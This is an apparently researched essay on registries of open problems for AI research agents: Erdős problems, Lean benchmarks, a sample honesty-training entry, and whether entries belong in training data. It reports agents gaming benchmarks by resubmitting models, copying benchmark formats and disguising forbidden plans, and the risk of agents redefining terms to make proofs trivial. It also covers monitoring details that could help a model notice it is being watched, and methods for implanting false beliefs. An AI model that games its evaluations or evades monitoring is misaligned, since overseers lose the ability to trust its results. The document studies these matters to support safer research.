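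### Questions in prose

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the site had 1,217 problems in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. Each problem is a short question in ordinary mathematical English, with its history and a discussion page.

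An agent can correctly answer one version of a question like this without answering the version its author meant. In January 2026 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the proof settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure Erdős meant that version. Mathematicians regarded the problem as fully resolved only after another Aristotle run, which built on a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

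Some questions are wrong as written. Problem 978 concerns the values f(n) of a polynomial of degree k. It originally read "Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k−2)-power-free?", meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides f(n). People trying to write it in a formal language found that it needed several more conditions, such as k being greater than 3 and not a power of two. Specialists might supply these conditions without noticing, but an agent could "solve" the problem with a case everyone meant to exclude.

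The label "open" can also be wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open and human experts evaluated the output. Some of the 13 results the project reported were solutions already in the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gathers 12,151 problem records from many such collections and marks 46% "unassessed" because the original lists didn't claim the problems were still open. Even its "open" label only repeats what the source claimed on a stated date. An alignment registry should include the same date field, because an agent can easily spend its whole budget on a question somebody has already answered.

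### Questions a program can mark

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a public library of problems written in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing it, the library has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems. An entry has an English sentence, a status tag, a subject code and the formal statement, with a placeholder for the proof. If the question asks for a value, the entry has a separate placeholder for the answer. An agent replaces the placeholders, and the checker accepts or rejects the result.

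Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. The library's maintainers have corrected 291 statements that didn't match their sources. They also audited a fixed set of 100 statements, mostly ones with known solutions, and found at least 14 that didn't match the original problem. Seven of these were still reasonable problems of similar difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original claim. Automated provers regularly attempt the whole library, and their successes mostly expose mistakes in the statements.

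When a program accepts a proof of a supposedly open problem, Yao and colleagues make it a rule to review the statement before claiming a discovery, because an error in the statement is more likely. The same rule would suit alignment, where researchers should check the benchmark first when a score is unexpectedly high.

A test also has to withstand an agent that looks for a way around it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a checker that compares the submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. Otherwise, an agent could redefine a term so that the conjecture became trivially true. The checker also rejects proofs that assume the result.

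They chose formal proofs over a simpler test in which the agent has to find an object, such as a graph, that a program can check directly. Most open problems require a general proof, and a search can't show that an object doesn't exist, so the agent would keep looking until its budget ran out. With a formal conjecture, the agent can prove either the statement or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task.

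Requiring a formal proof adds work. An OpenAI model's solution to a famous Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. An agent may therefore have the right idea and still fail to produce a formal proof.

### Sixty-eight hard questions and a fixed budget

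For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting, all open in August 2026. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five:

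| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than the official limit. After the benchmark run, a record that listed these problems as "attempted, not solved" would have been accurate but discouraging, unless it also gave the budget. With the extra attempts, the total came to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

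By 29 October 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Solutions found outside the benchmark's fixed protocol don't count toward any model's score.

A clear test doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep trying. Yao and colleagues gave seven models 40 recently solved problems with Lean statements, three hours per problem and no access to the published solutions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two OpenAI models typically stopped within about four minutes. When the software resumed their sessions and told them how much time was left, Sonnet 5.5 went from no solutions to four and GPT-6.1-sol from two to seven. Many of Sonnet's resumed sessions still stalled as it repeated that no progress was possible. Resuming hardly helped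 the open-weight models, which had already been working longer. Putting a budget in an entry is useful, but the software running the agent may have to enforce it.

Agents were much better at using existing answers. With web access, the best run solved 27 of the 40, and 167 of the 181 successes across all models came from attempts that had opened a published solution. On one Erdős problem, 11 of the 14 attempts with live web access succeeded, each after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread, while none of the 28 attempts without it did. This is good evidence that agents use the links in an entry, so a registry should remove solved questions from any test of an agent's own ability.

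### A briefing for an alignment problem

Chen and colleagues published the template for their briefing with excerpts from the one on hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support. Its five parts do much of the work of a Lean statement:

- Failure definition: when the model answers from a document, summarises it or checks a claim, it must assert only what the source supports. It mustn't abandon a correct verdict under pressure, and it must stay useful.
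- Scoring: the weakest benchmark limits the total, and general ability must stay above a minimum. Refusing, hedging or always rejecting a claim can't raise the score.
- Benchmarks: for RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to a source, the starting score is 0.577 and the hint is to use only what the passage states.
- Hidden test: a notice that an unseen benchmark will re-test the result.
- Hard rules: no benchmark data, no training data from a larger model, one submission per cycle and a fixed computing budget.

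Chen and colleagues name the scored benchmarks because human researchers also know which benchmarks they are trying to improve. They keep the test examples private, and for hallucination the hidden benchmark uses a different dataset. To ensure that progress is possible and measurable, they choose only benchmarks on which the untrained model scores between 0.05 and 0.9 and which have at least 25 separately graded examples.

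The ban on shortcuts was necessary. Monitoring models flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan (some cases fell into more than one group). Only the resubmissions worked, and only one of them reached the top three on its leaderboard.

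Another rule, the minimum for general ability, was looser than it sounds, because a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points on each ability test before it failed. Instruction-following fell on all ten problems, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss. An entry should therefore include both the rule and the smallest loss that its test can detect.

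Under the briefing, agents can raise the score, but no result would show that a failure can't be fixed. A run therefore ends when time runs out or progress stops. This is fine for engineering, where any improvement is welcome, but a research question needs an outcome that counts as "no", or agents will only report partial success.

### When the test isn't the question

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They argue that automation could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

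Their argument depends on which errors reviewers miss. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that humans don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Later, agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow. Other sciences can survive bad judgement because experiments eventually correct it. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

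Chen and colleagues answer that their own agents avoid this danger because a benchmark score, not a fallible person's judgment, determines whether a method works. The scoring does seem to avoid it, but somebody still has to judge whether the benchmark resembles the situations people care about. Chen and colleagues say that their evaluations are only proxies for how a deployed model behaves.

Bowkis and colleagues use honesty to illustrate the gap between the real task and the one an agent is trained on. The real task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest. Such a design is hard to mark, so a developer could instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent may become very good at this, but if those tests don't measure honesty well, its skill won't help with the real task. They add that the problem will grow if agents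 start writing their own metrics, because a hidden flaw in a metric affects all the research that optimises for it.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of the field. He distinguishes empirical and conceptual research from "number go up" work, which is evaluated mostly by a metric. Chen and colleagues' study is mostly "number go up" work. Empirical alignment research is harder to evaluate because people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can test rival interpretations with further experiments. He thinks people have a good record of judging empirical research and a much weaker record with conceptual research. He expects empirical alignment research to be about as hard to automate as research in biology or physics.

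A single open question can contain several questions that have to be approached differently. "Did the honesty score rise?" can be answered by measurement, "why did it rise?" calls for more experiments, and "does this show that we can trust a more capable model?" may have no available test. A registry that stored only the first question would make the problem look much easier than it is.

### One question, rewritten

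In prose, an open question about honesty might read: "Does honesty training carry over to questions that humans can't check?" An agent could approach this in many ways, most of which wouldn't settle it. "Honesty training" could mean dozens of methods, "carry over" has no threshold, and it isn't obvious how to score the result if nobody can check the answers.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes with known answers. One is a task that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The other is a research problem that somebody solved after the model's training data ends. An entry could use both:

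- Question: consistency training teaches a model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure to lie. If the training uses only questions that non-experts can check, does the model also become more honest on questions they can't check?
- Status: open, with the date of the last literature search.
- Partial results: Chen and colleagues' best method against deception uses this kind of training. It also reduced deception on a hidden benchmark and on a model 4.5 times larger. Neither test separated questions that people can check from questions they can't.
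- Question sets: on the easy set, non-experts can reliably tell true answers from false ones. On the hard set, they do no better than guessing, even with web access, but experts agree on the answers.
- Measure: how often the model gives the right answer under pressure, counting only questions that the untrained model reliably gets right without pressure.
- Test: for each set, work out what share of the gap to a perfect score the training closed. The answer is yes if the share on the hard set is at least half the share on the easy set, and no if it is lower. If the training closes less than a fifth of the gap on the easy set, the run settles nothing.
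- Hidden re-test: questions from research completed after the model's training data ends.
- Doesn't count: refusing or hedging on hard questions; training on expert-only questions or copies of their format; moving questions between the sets after seeing results; reporting the best of several identical runs.
- Budget: the computing time allowed, with at least three training runs, all reported.
- Left to people: whether a gap between non-experts and experts tells us anything about questions that no human can check.

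Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained model scores 60% on both sets, and that training raises it to 84% on the easy set and 66% on the hard set. The shares of the gap closed are

(84 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.6 and (66 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.15

The hard share is a quarter of the easy one, below the threshold of a half, so the answer is no. An agent given the prose question might have written a paper reporting that honesty improved on both sets, which would also be true. The threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops the agent from choosing one after seeing the result.

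The entry names one method and sets a threshold so that a negative result is as informative as a positive one. A question such as "can any training make honesty carry over?" has the same weakness as a search for a mathematical object, because no number of failures would show that the answer is no. When the question is limited to one method and a threshold, a negative result becomes a dead-end entry with its conditions already written.

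The measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody is pressing it, because a correct answer shows that the model knows it. A model that consistently hid what it knew would answer wrongly with or without pressure, so the test would drop the questions that matter most. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a similar problem, in which a reporter might say what a human would believe instead of what the model knows. The entry should link to that problem as unsolved, so that nobody treats a pass as a general result about honesty.

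### Does a registry favour what people can score?

If agents take up questions that come with tests, a registry of them could draw work away from questions that nobody knows how to test. The mathematical collections show how this might happen. Although Yao and colleagues looked for problems in every field they could, 93.4% of their records are mathematics and only 70 are about machine learning. Only 16% of the records have a Lean statement. Number theory and combinatorics account for more than half of the statements in Formal Conjectures, and its maintainers admit a bias toward famous conjectures and Erdős problems.

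What people have formalised can determine what agents attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a system that ran over all 353 Erdős statements then in the library and resolved nine. Those were the statements volunteers had formalised, and nobody had selected them for mathematical interest. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examines 50 open problems that researchers fully resolved with substantial help from AI, 14 of them explicitly linked to Erdős. A visible list may have attracted the effort, but the problems may also have been easier. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

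The distortion would probably do more harm in alignment than in mathematics. A theorem that nobody cares about is still true, and at worst proving it wastes some computing time. Many high scores on measurable failures could make a system look safe when its dangerous failures haven't been tested. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, so their agents have nothing to measure their work against.

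Carlsmith's work suggests one reply, that automated empirical researchers could run many experiments on how to supervise AI, how training generalises and how to detect scheming, and that the results would help people evaluate conceptual work. Some conceptual questions also become empirical, as questions about deceptive models did once models were capable enough to test them on. The reply is persuasive as long as empirical work comes first and conceptual work can wait. Carlsmith thinks this is probably true of building an automated researcher as good as the best humans, but he doesn't think it's true all the way to superintelligence.

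The substitutes from Bowkis and colleagues are a more direct answer because they give some hard-to-judge tasks a known result. But agents could get good at questions that experts can answer without getting better at questions that nobody can answer.

A registry can also accept questions that have no automatic score and name another way to judge the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 ordinary-language proofs, two or three to each proof. The referees could ask for revisions and comment on originality, which a program can't do. But their judgements were subjective, and people have to repeat the work for every new system. In alignment, experts often disagree about what good work looks like, so an entry would also need to say who the referees are and what happens when they disagree.

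An open question also needs a place to report partial progress. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, gives no credit to an agent that shows a conjecture depends on a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians value such results. For the honesty question, an agent might discover that the hard set can't measure honesty at all. That finding would be more valuable than a high score on the set, but an agent asked only for a score might never mention it.

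Of these remedies, choosing the questions before writing the tests seems the most useful. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures for interest and difficulty. Formal Conjectures already had statements for 50 of them, so Epoch AI used AI to formalise the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the results. Alignment researchers could start with the questions that matter most to a safety decision and then write whatever test each one allows. Questions with no adequate test would stay on the list, marked as such, so that a person or an agent could try to write one.

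## What changes when the record is part of a model's training data?

In the tests described so far, agents received records through the context window, but a developer can also add records to a model's training data. Nobody seems to have trained a research agent on a registry of alignment results and measured whether its research improved. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on large sets of documents, then tested the models' beliefs or behavior.

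### Training compared with retrieval

An agent can retrieve a new entry as soon as somebody adds it. A model trained on the entry becomes available only after a developer gathers text for the next model, trains it and releases it. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of text, takes less time, but the model's owner has to allow it.

A registry would also make up a tiny share of the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models on about 550 billion tokens and put this at roughly a quarter of the total for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Llama 2 therefore trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a registry has 4,000 entries of 500 tokens each:

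- Size of the registry: 4,000 × 500 = 2 million tokens.
- Share of the training text: 2 million / 2 trillion = one millionth.
- Versions of every entry needed to reach 1%: 20 billion / 2 million = 10,000.

A 500-token entry fills 0.25% of a 200,000-token context window, which is ten million times its share of Llama 2's training text. Newer models probably train on more text, which would make that share even smaller.

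Training also separates a claim from its source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) trained models on documents asserting false claims and varied who made the claims. The models believed the claims to about the same degree whether they came from famous experts, invented experts or no experts. A model trained on a registry would probably believe a checked entry no more than an unchecked one, and nobody could tell from its answer which entry it had relied on. When an agent retrieves entries instead, its log shows which file it opened.

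Maintainers can quickly correct a stored entry, but if a model learned the error in training, even a correction in its context window may not work. Slocum and colleagues told their trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but the models' belief in the false claim fell only slightly. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) put a full account of the truth in the prompt. The models switched to the true option in multiple-choice questions, but their answers to open questions changed much less. An agent that learned a wrong result in training might therefore load the corrected entry and still base its plans on the wrong result.

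The main advantage of training is that the agent doesn't have to search. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven and factored it into its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, though the prompts never mentioned the claim. Putting the claim in the prompt had a similar effect, but somebody had to know it was relevant. An agent that had learned in training how direct preference optimisation (DPO) can backfire might remember this without thinking to look it up.

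### Writing for AI readers

The older proposal to save researchers' edit histories, screen recordings and conversations was meant from the start to produce training data. Its author hoped that a model could learn to do research by predicting, for instance, the next change to a half-finished document. One reason for alignment researchers to go first was that a special dataset would speed up their work without helping people building more capable AI as much. But recording oneself is intrusive, leaks could expose private conversations or risky findings, and one researcher estimated that his work would take 10–20% longer if he narrated it aloud.

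No public collection of this kind seems to exist as of October 2026. The research agents in Anthropic's studies run on general-purpose Claude models, and the published accounts don't mention any training on researchers' working habits. Agents produce written logs of their work without extra effort, and Liu and colleagues' research packages use these logs. The logs mostly show how agents do research, so they do little to relieve the shortage of expert examples that Carlsmith described.

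Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates his doubts about writing for AI with the example of an essay arguing for atheism. He thinks companies will probably train their models to be neutral about religion, whatever the models have read. If they don't, a model might roughly average everything in its training text, and only someone who published thousands of related books would influence the result. He adds that a model that could think the question through wouldn't need the essay.

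No published reply seems to answer the essay directly. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims about recent events, which nothing in the training data contradicted, were among the easiest to implant. This gives some support to the idea that his doubts apply less to experimental results. Arguments can also change a model's views if a developer concentrates them in its training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their views shifted, though less on questions further from the training topics, and their results on a test of gender bias also changed. Neither result shows that a single essay posted online would affect a model.

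### How many documents does a belief take?

Wang and colleagues wanted to change models' beliefs on purpose. One possible use is to teach a model false instructions for a dangerous procedure, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives useless advice. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across many contexts. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and list the key facts.
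2. Have a language model think of documents that might mention each fact, such as news articles or textbook chapters, and write them.
3. Have a model revise each document so that it agrees with the description.
4. Fine-tune the target model on the documents, usually 40,000 of them, as if they were ordinary web text.

Training on synthetic documents taught models all but the most implausible claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised the error when it was shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was true. The most relevant result for a registry is that synthetic documents containing true news from after the model's training cutoff taught it roughly as well as the same amount of real news text.

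Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents made a drastic difference. In June 2025 they added a correction, saying that a bug had left the unrevised documents inconsistent with the description and that revising helped less than they had thought. Slocum and colleagues also found that consistency and direct statements of the claim mattered more than realism.

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents to find out how much repetition a belief needs. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. They also varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. With few distinct prompts, the model answered direct questions about the claim just as well but was much worse at using the claim in related problems. For plausible claims, repeating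 a smaller set of documents many times was often enough. For one implausible claim, about code that human reviewers supposedly ignore, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50% with the same amount of training.

If a registry's maintainers only copied each entry many times, a model might learn to recite the lesson without using it in a new experiment. They would do better to put the lesson into different kinds of text, such as a discussion of a failed run, a review that raises the problem and a plan that avoids it. Slocum and colleagues' costs were $16 to $80 per 40,000 documents, depending on the model that wrote them. At those rates, 10,000 versions of each of the 4,000 entries would cost between $16,000 and $80,000. This is affordable, but an error in the original entry would appear in nearly all of its versions. Training also works best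 when the documents are consistent, so it suits claims that everyone agrees on better than entries with disputed conditions and counterexamples.

Training can also have side effects. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that implanting a claim in a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) changed related beliefs but also some unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters kept its unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones.

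Combining training with prompting may avoid some of these problems. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training on documents that each come with the relevant fact in a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Models trained this way believed the fact more than models that only saw it in a prompt, though they still gave it up under repeated push-back. Some willingness to give up a belief is useful for a registry, since an agent should drop an entry when its own experiment contradicts it.

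### Adding and removing text about AI

A registry of alignment results would contain many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. Some researchers worry that such text leads models to expect AI to behave badly and then to behave that way themselves, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They compared four versions, which differed only in what they read about AI:

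- Unfiltered: ordinary web text.
- Filtered: the same text without documents that a list of terms flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human minds. The list flagged 9.3% of the main training text, and other documents filled the gap.
- Misaligned examples: ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems choose the harmful option.
- Aligned examples: ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

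Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, in forms ranging from research papers to film plots. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-option questions, based on AI safety texts. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks.

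Tice and colleagues then trained every version on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by DPO on the same 270,000 pairs of answers. They also trained versions that saw synthetic documents only in the last 1% of the initial training. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful option.

| Version | Before later training, article questions | Before later training, textbook questions | After later training, article questions |
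|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misaligned examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned examples at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on the textbook questions. Later training shrank the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned examples throughout from 36 points to 22. Misaligned examples throughout training raised the harmful rate slightly at first, but that model ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. When the misaligned examples came at the end, the harm lasted. All the models with aligned examples scored lower on general ability tests, by 2 to 4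 points on average.

The results from adding documents at the end of training show that a text's share of the training data is a poor guide to its influence. The late documents totaled about 500 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the data, but they changed the model's answers more than documents with ten times as many tokens did when spread throughout training. This partly addresses Alexander's worry about averaging. However, the developer decides what goes in last, and a writer who posts an essay online has no say in it.

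Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. Fiction did much worse than the targeted documents. Stories may contain too much plot and scenery, or the targeted documents may have had an advantage because they resembled the test questions. If the first explanation is right, a registry's plain accounts of what someone tried and what happened would probably teach a model more than novels about loyal AI.

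The study has serious limits. A model that picks A or B in a made-up scenario may act differently when it has real tools, and these models were too small to work as agents. Cost kept Tice and colleagues from repeating the training runs. The safety examples in later training mostly concerned misuse by users, not deception or power seeking, so this was an easier test of whether the effects of early training last than a developer's full training would be.

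### What later training can undo

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues ran a tougher test, with models of up to about 110 billion parameters and as much as a billion tokens of documents. The models' task was to assign ships to trade routes. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximised profit. The models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. In the final test, where the two motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

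Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens about it. In conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. The agents that gathered evidence and then ignored it behaved similarly. A research agent could learn from a registry that small pilot runs prevent expensive mistakes, say so when asked, and skip the pilot because its later training rewarded high scores.

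Models also had trouble with rules they had only read about. The charter had seven rules, two of which never appeared in the example decisions. One model followed these two 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

Other studies are more encouraging. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about how they should behave and then on identical examples, and the models adopted different values. Anthropic reports that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing it examples alone, and that doing both works best. Baines and colleagues also found the best results when documents and examples agreed. A training corpus for research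 agents should probably pair each lesson with complete runs in which a researcher applied it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up Tice and colleagues' hypothesis. According to commentary on the results, the training brought gains in chat but no broad improvement on agentic tests of scheming. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI. If that holds up, the documents may work mainly by making the subject familiar, and a registry full of failures would be less dangerous as training text than it sounds.

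### Should some safety material stay out?

There are three reasons to keep some alignment research out of training data. Text about misbehaving AI may make a model more likely to misbehave, as the filtered model's lower rates of misbehaviour suggest. Detailed accounts of monitoring could help a model work out when people are watching it, and Tice and colleagues say filtering remains important in this case. Finally, a model that has read a test's questions, or a close description of how the test works, may score well for reasons unrelated to what the test measures.

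The first reason looks weakest on current evidence. After later training, filtering lowered the harmful rate by only four points. Among the models trained on aligned examples throughout, the filtered one scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one, 16% against 13%. Filtering by topic also removes useful discussion along with the harmful kind, and Tice and colleagues suspect that their filtered model chose badly partly because its training data included no discussion of such dilemmas.

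Removing the topic entirely would also make models worse at alignment research. An agent that knew nothing about deception couldn't design a good test for it. But the same model may be both the researcher and the system under study, so knowledge that helps it design tests could compromise the tests run on it. Developers could leave sensitive details out of the training text and let the agent retrieve them only in sessions where its task requires them. Apart from any effect on accuracy, retrieval lets maintainers grant or refuse access to a file, while anything in the weights is present wherever the model is used.

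Developers collect public web pages in bulk, so a public registry will probably end up in training data unless its maintainers prevent it. They could mark sensitive entries with a fixed phrase so that developers can filter them out, but a summary on another site might drop the phrase. Any agent with web access could also read the entries online. Entries that would do real harm if a model learned them therefore shouldn't be published in full. For most of them, it should be enough to publish the finding and withhold the test questions and the monitor's exact settings.

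### Where each kind of entry belongs

| Entry | Best route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, standard methods and long-settled results | Training | They rarely change, and varied accounts already exist |
| Full accounts of how researchers worked, including their mistakes | Training, after privacy checks | They show lessons in use and are too long to load each time |
| Recent results and failed attempts, with their conditions | Retrieval | Agents need exact figures, and later work may overturn them |
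| The status of open questions | Retrieval | Somebody may solve a question next week |
| Claims that nobody has checked | Retrieval, with a label | Training would probably lose the label |
| Hidden test questions and details of how monitors work | Neither | Models under test shouldn't see them |

Some entries are worth splitting between training data and retrieval. The failure of DPO on a small set of answer pairs contains a general lesson, that training can weaken the behaviour it is meant to strengthen, and a specific measurement, the fall in one model's refusals. The lesson is better suited to the training data, because an agent working on another behaviour would have no reason to search for it. Retrieval suits the measurement because the agent can see its source and conditions. An agent that had learned the lesson might then look up the measurement before using DPO. Nobody has tested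 this combination, and Baines and colleagues' results suggest that the lesson would need worked examples, both in the documents and in later training, before it reliably changed what the agent did.
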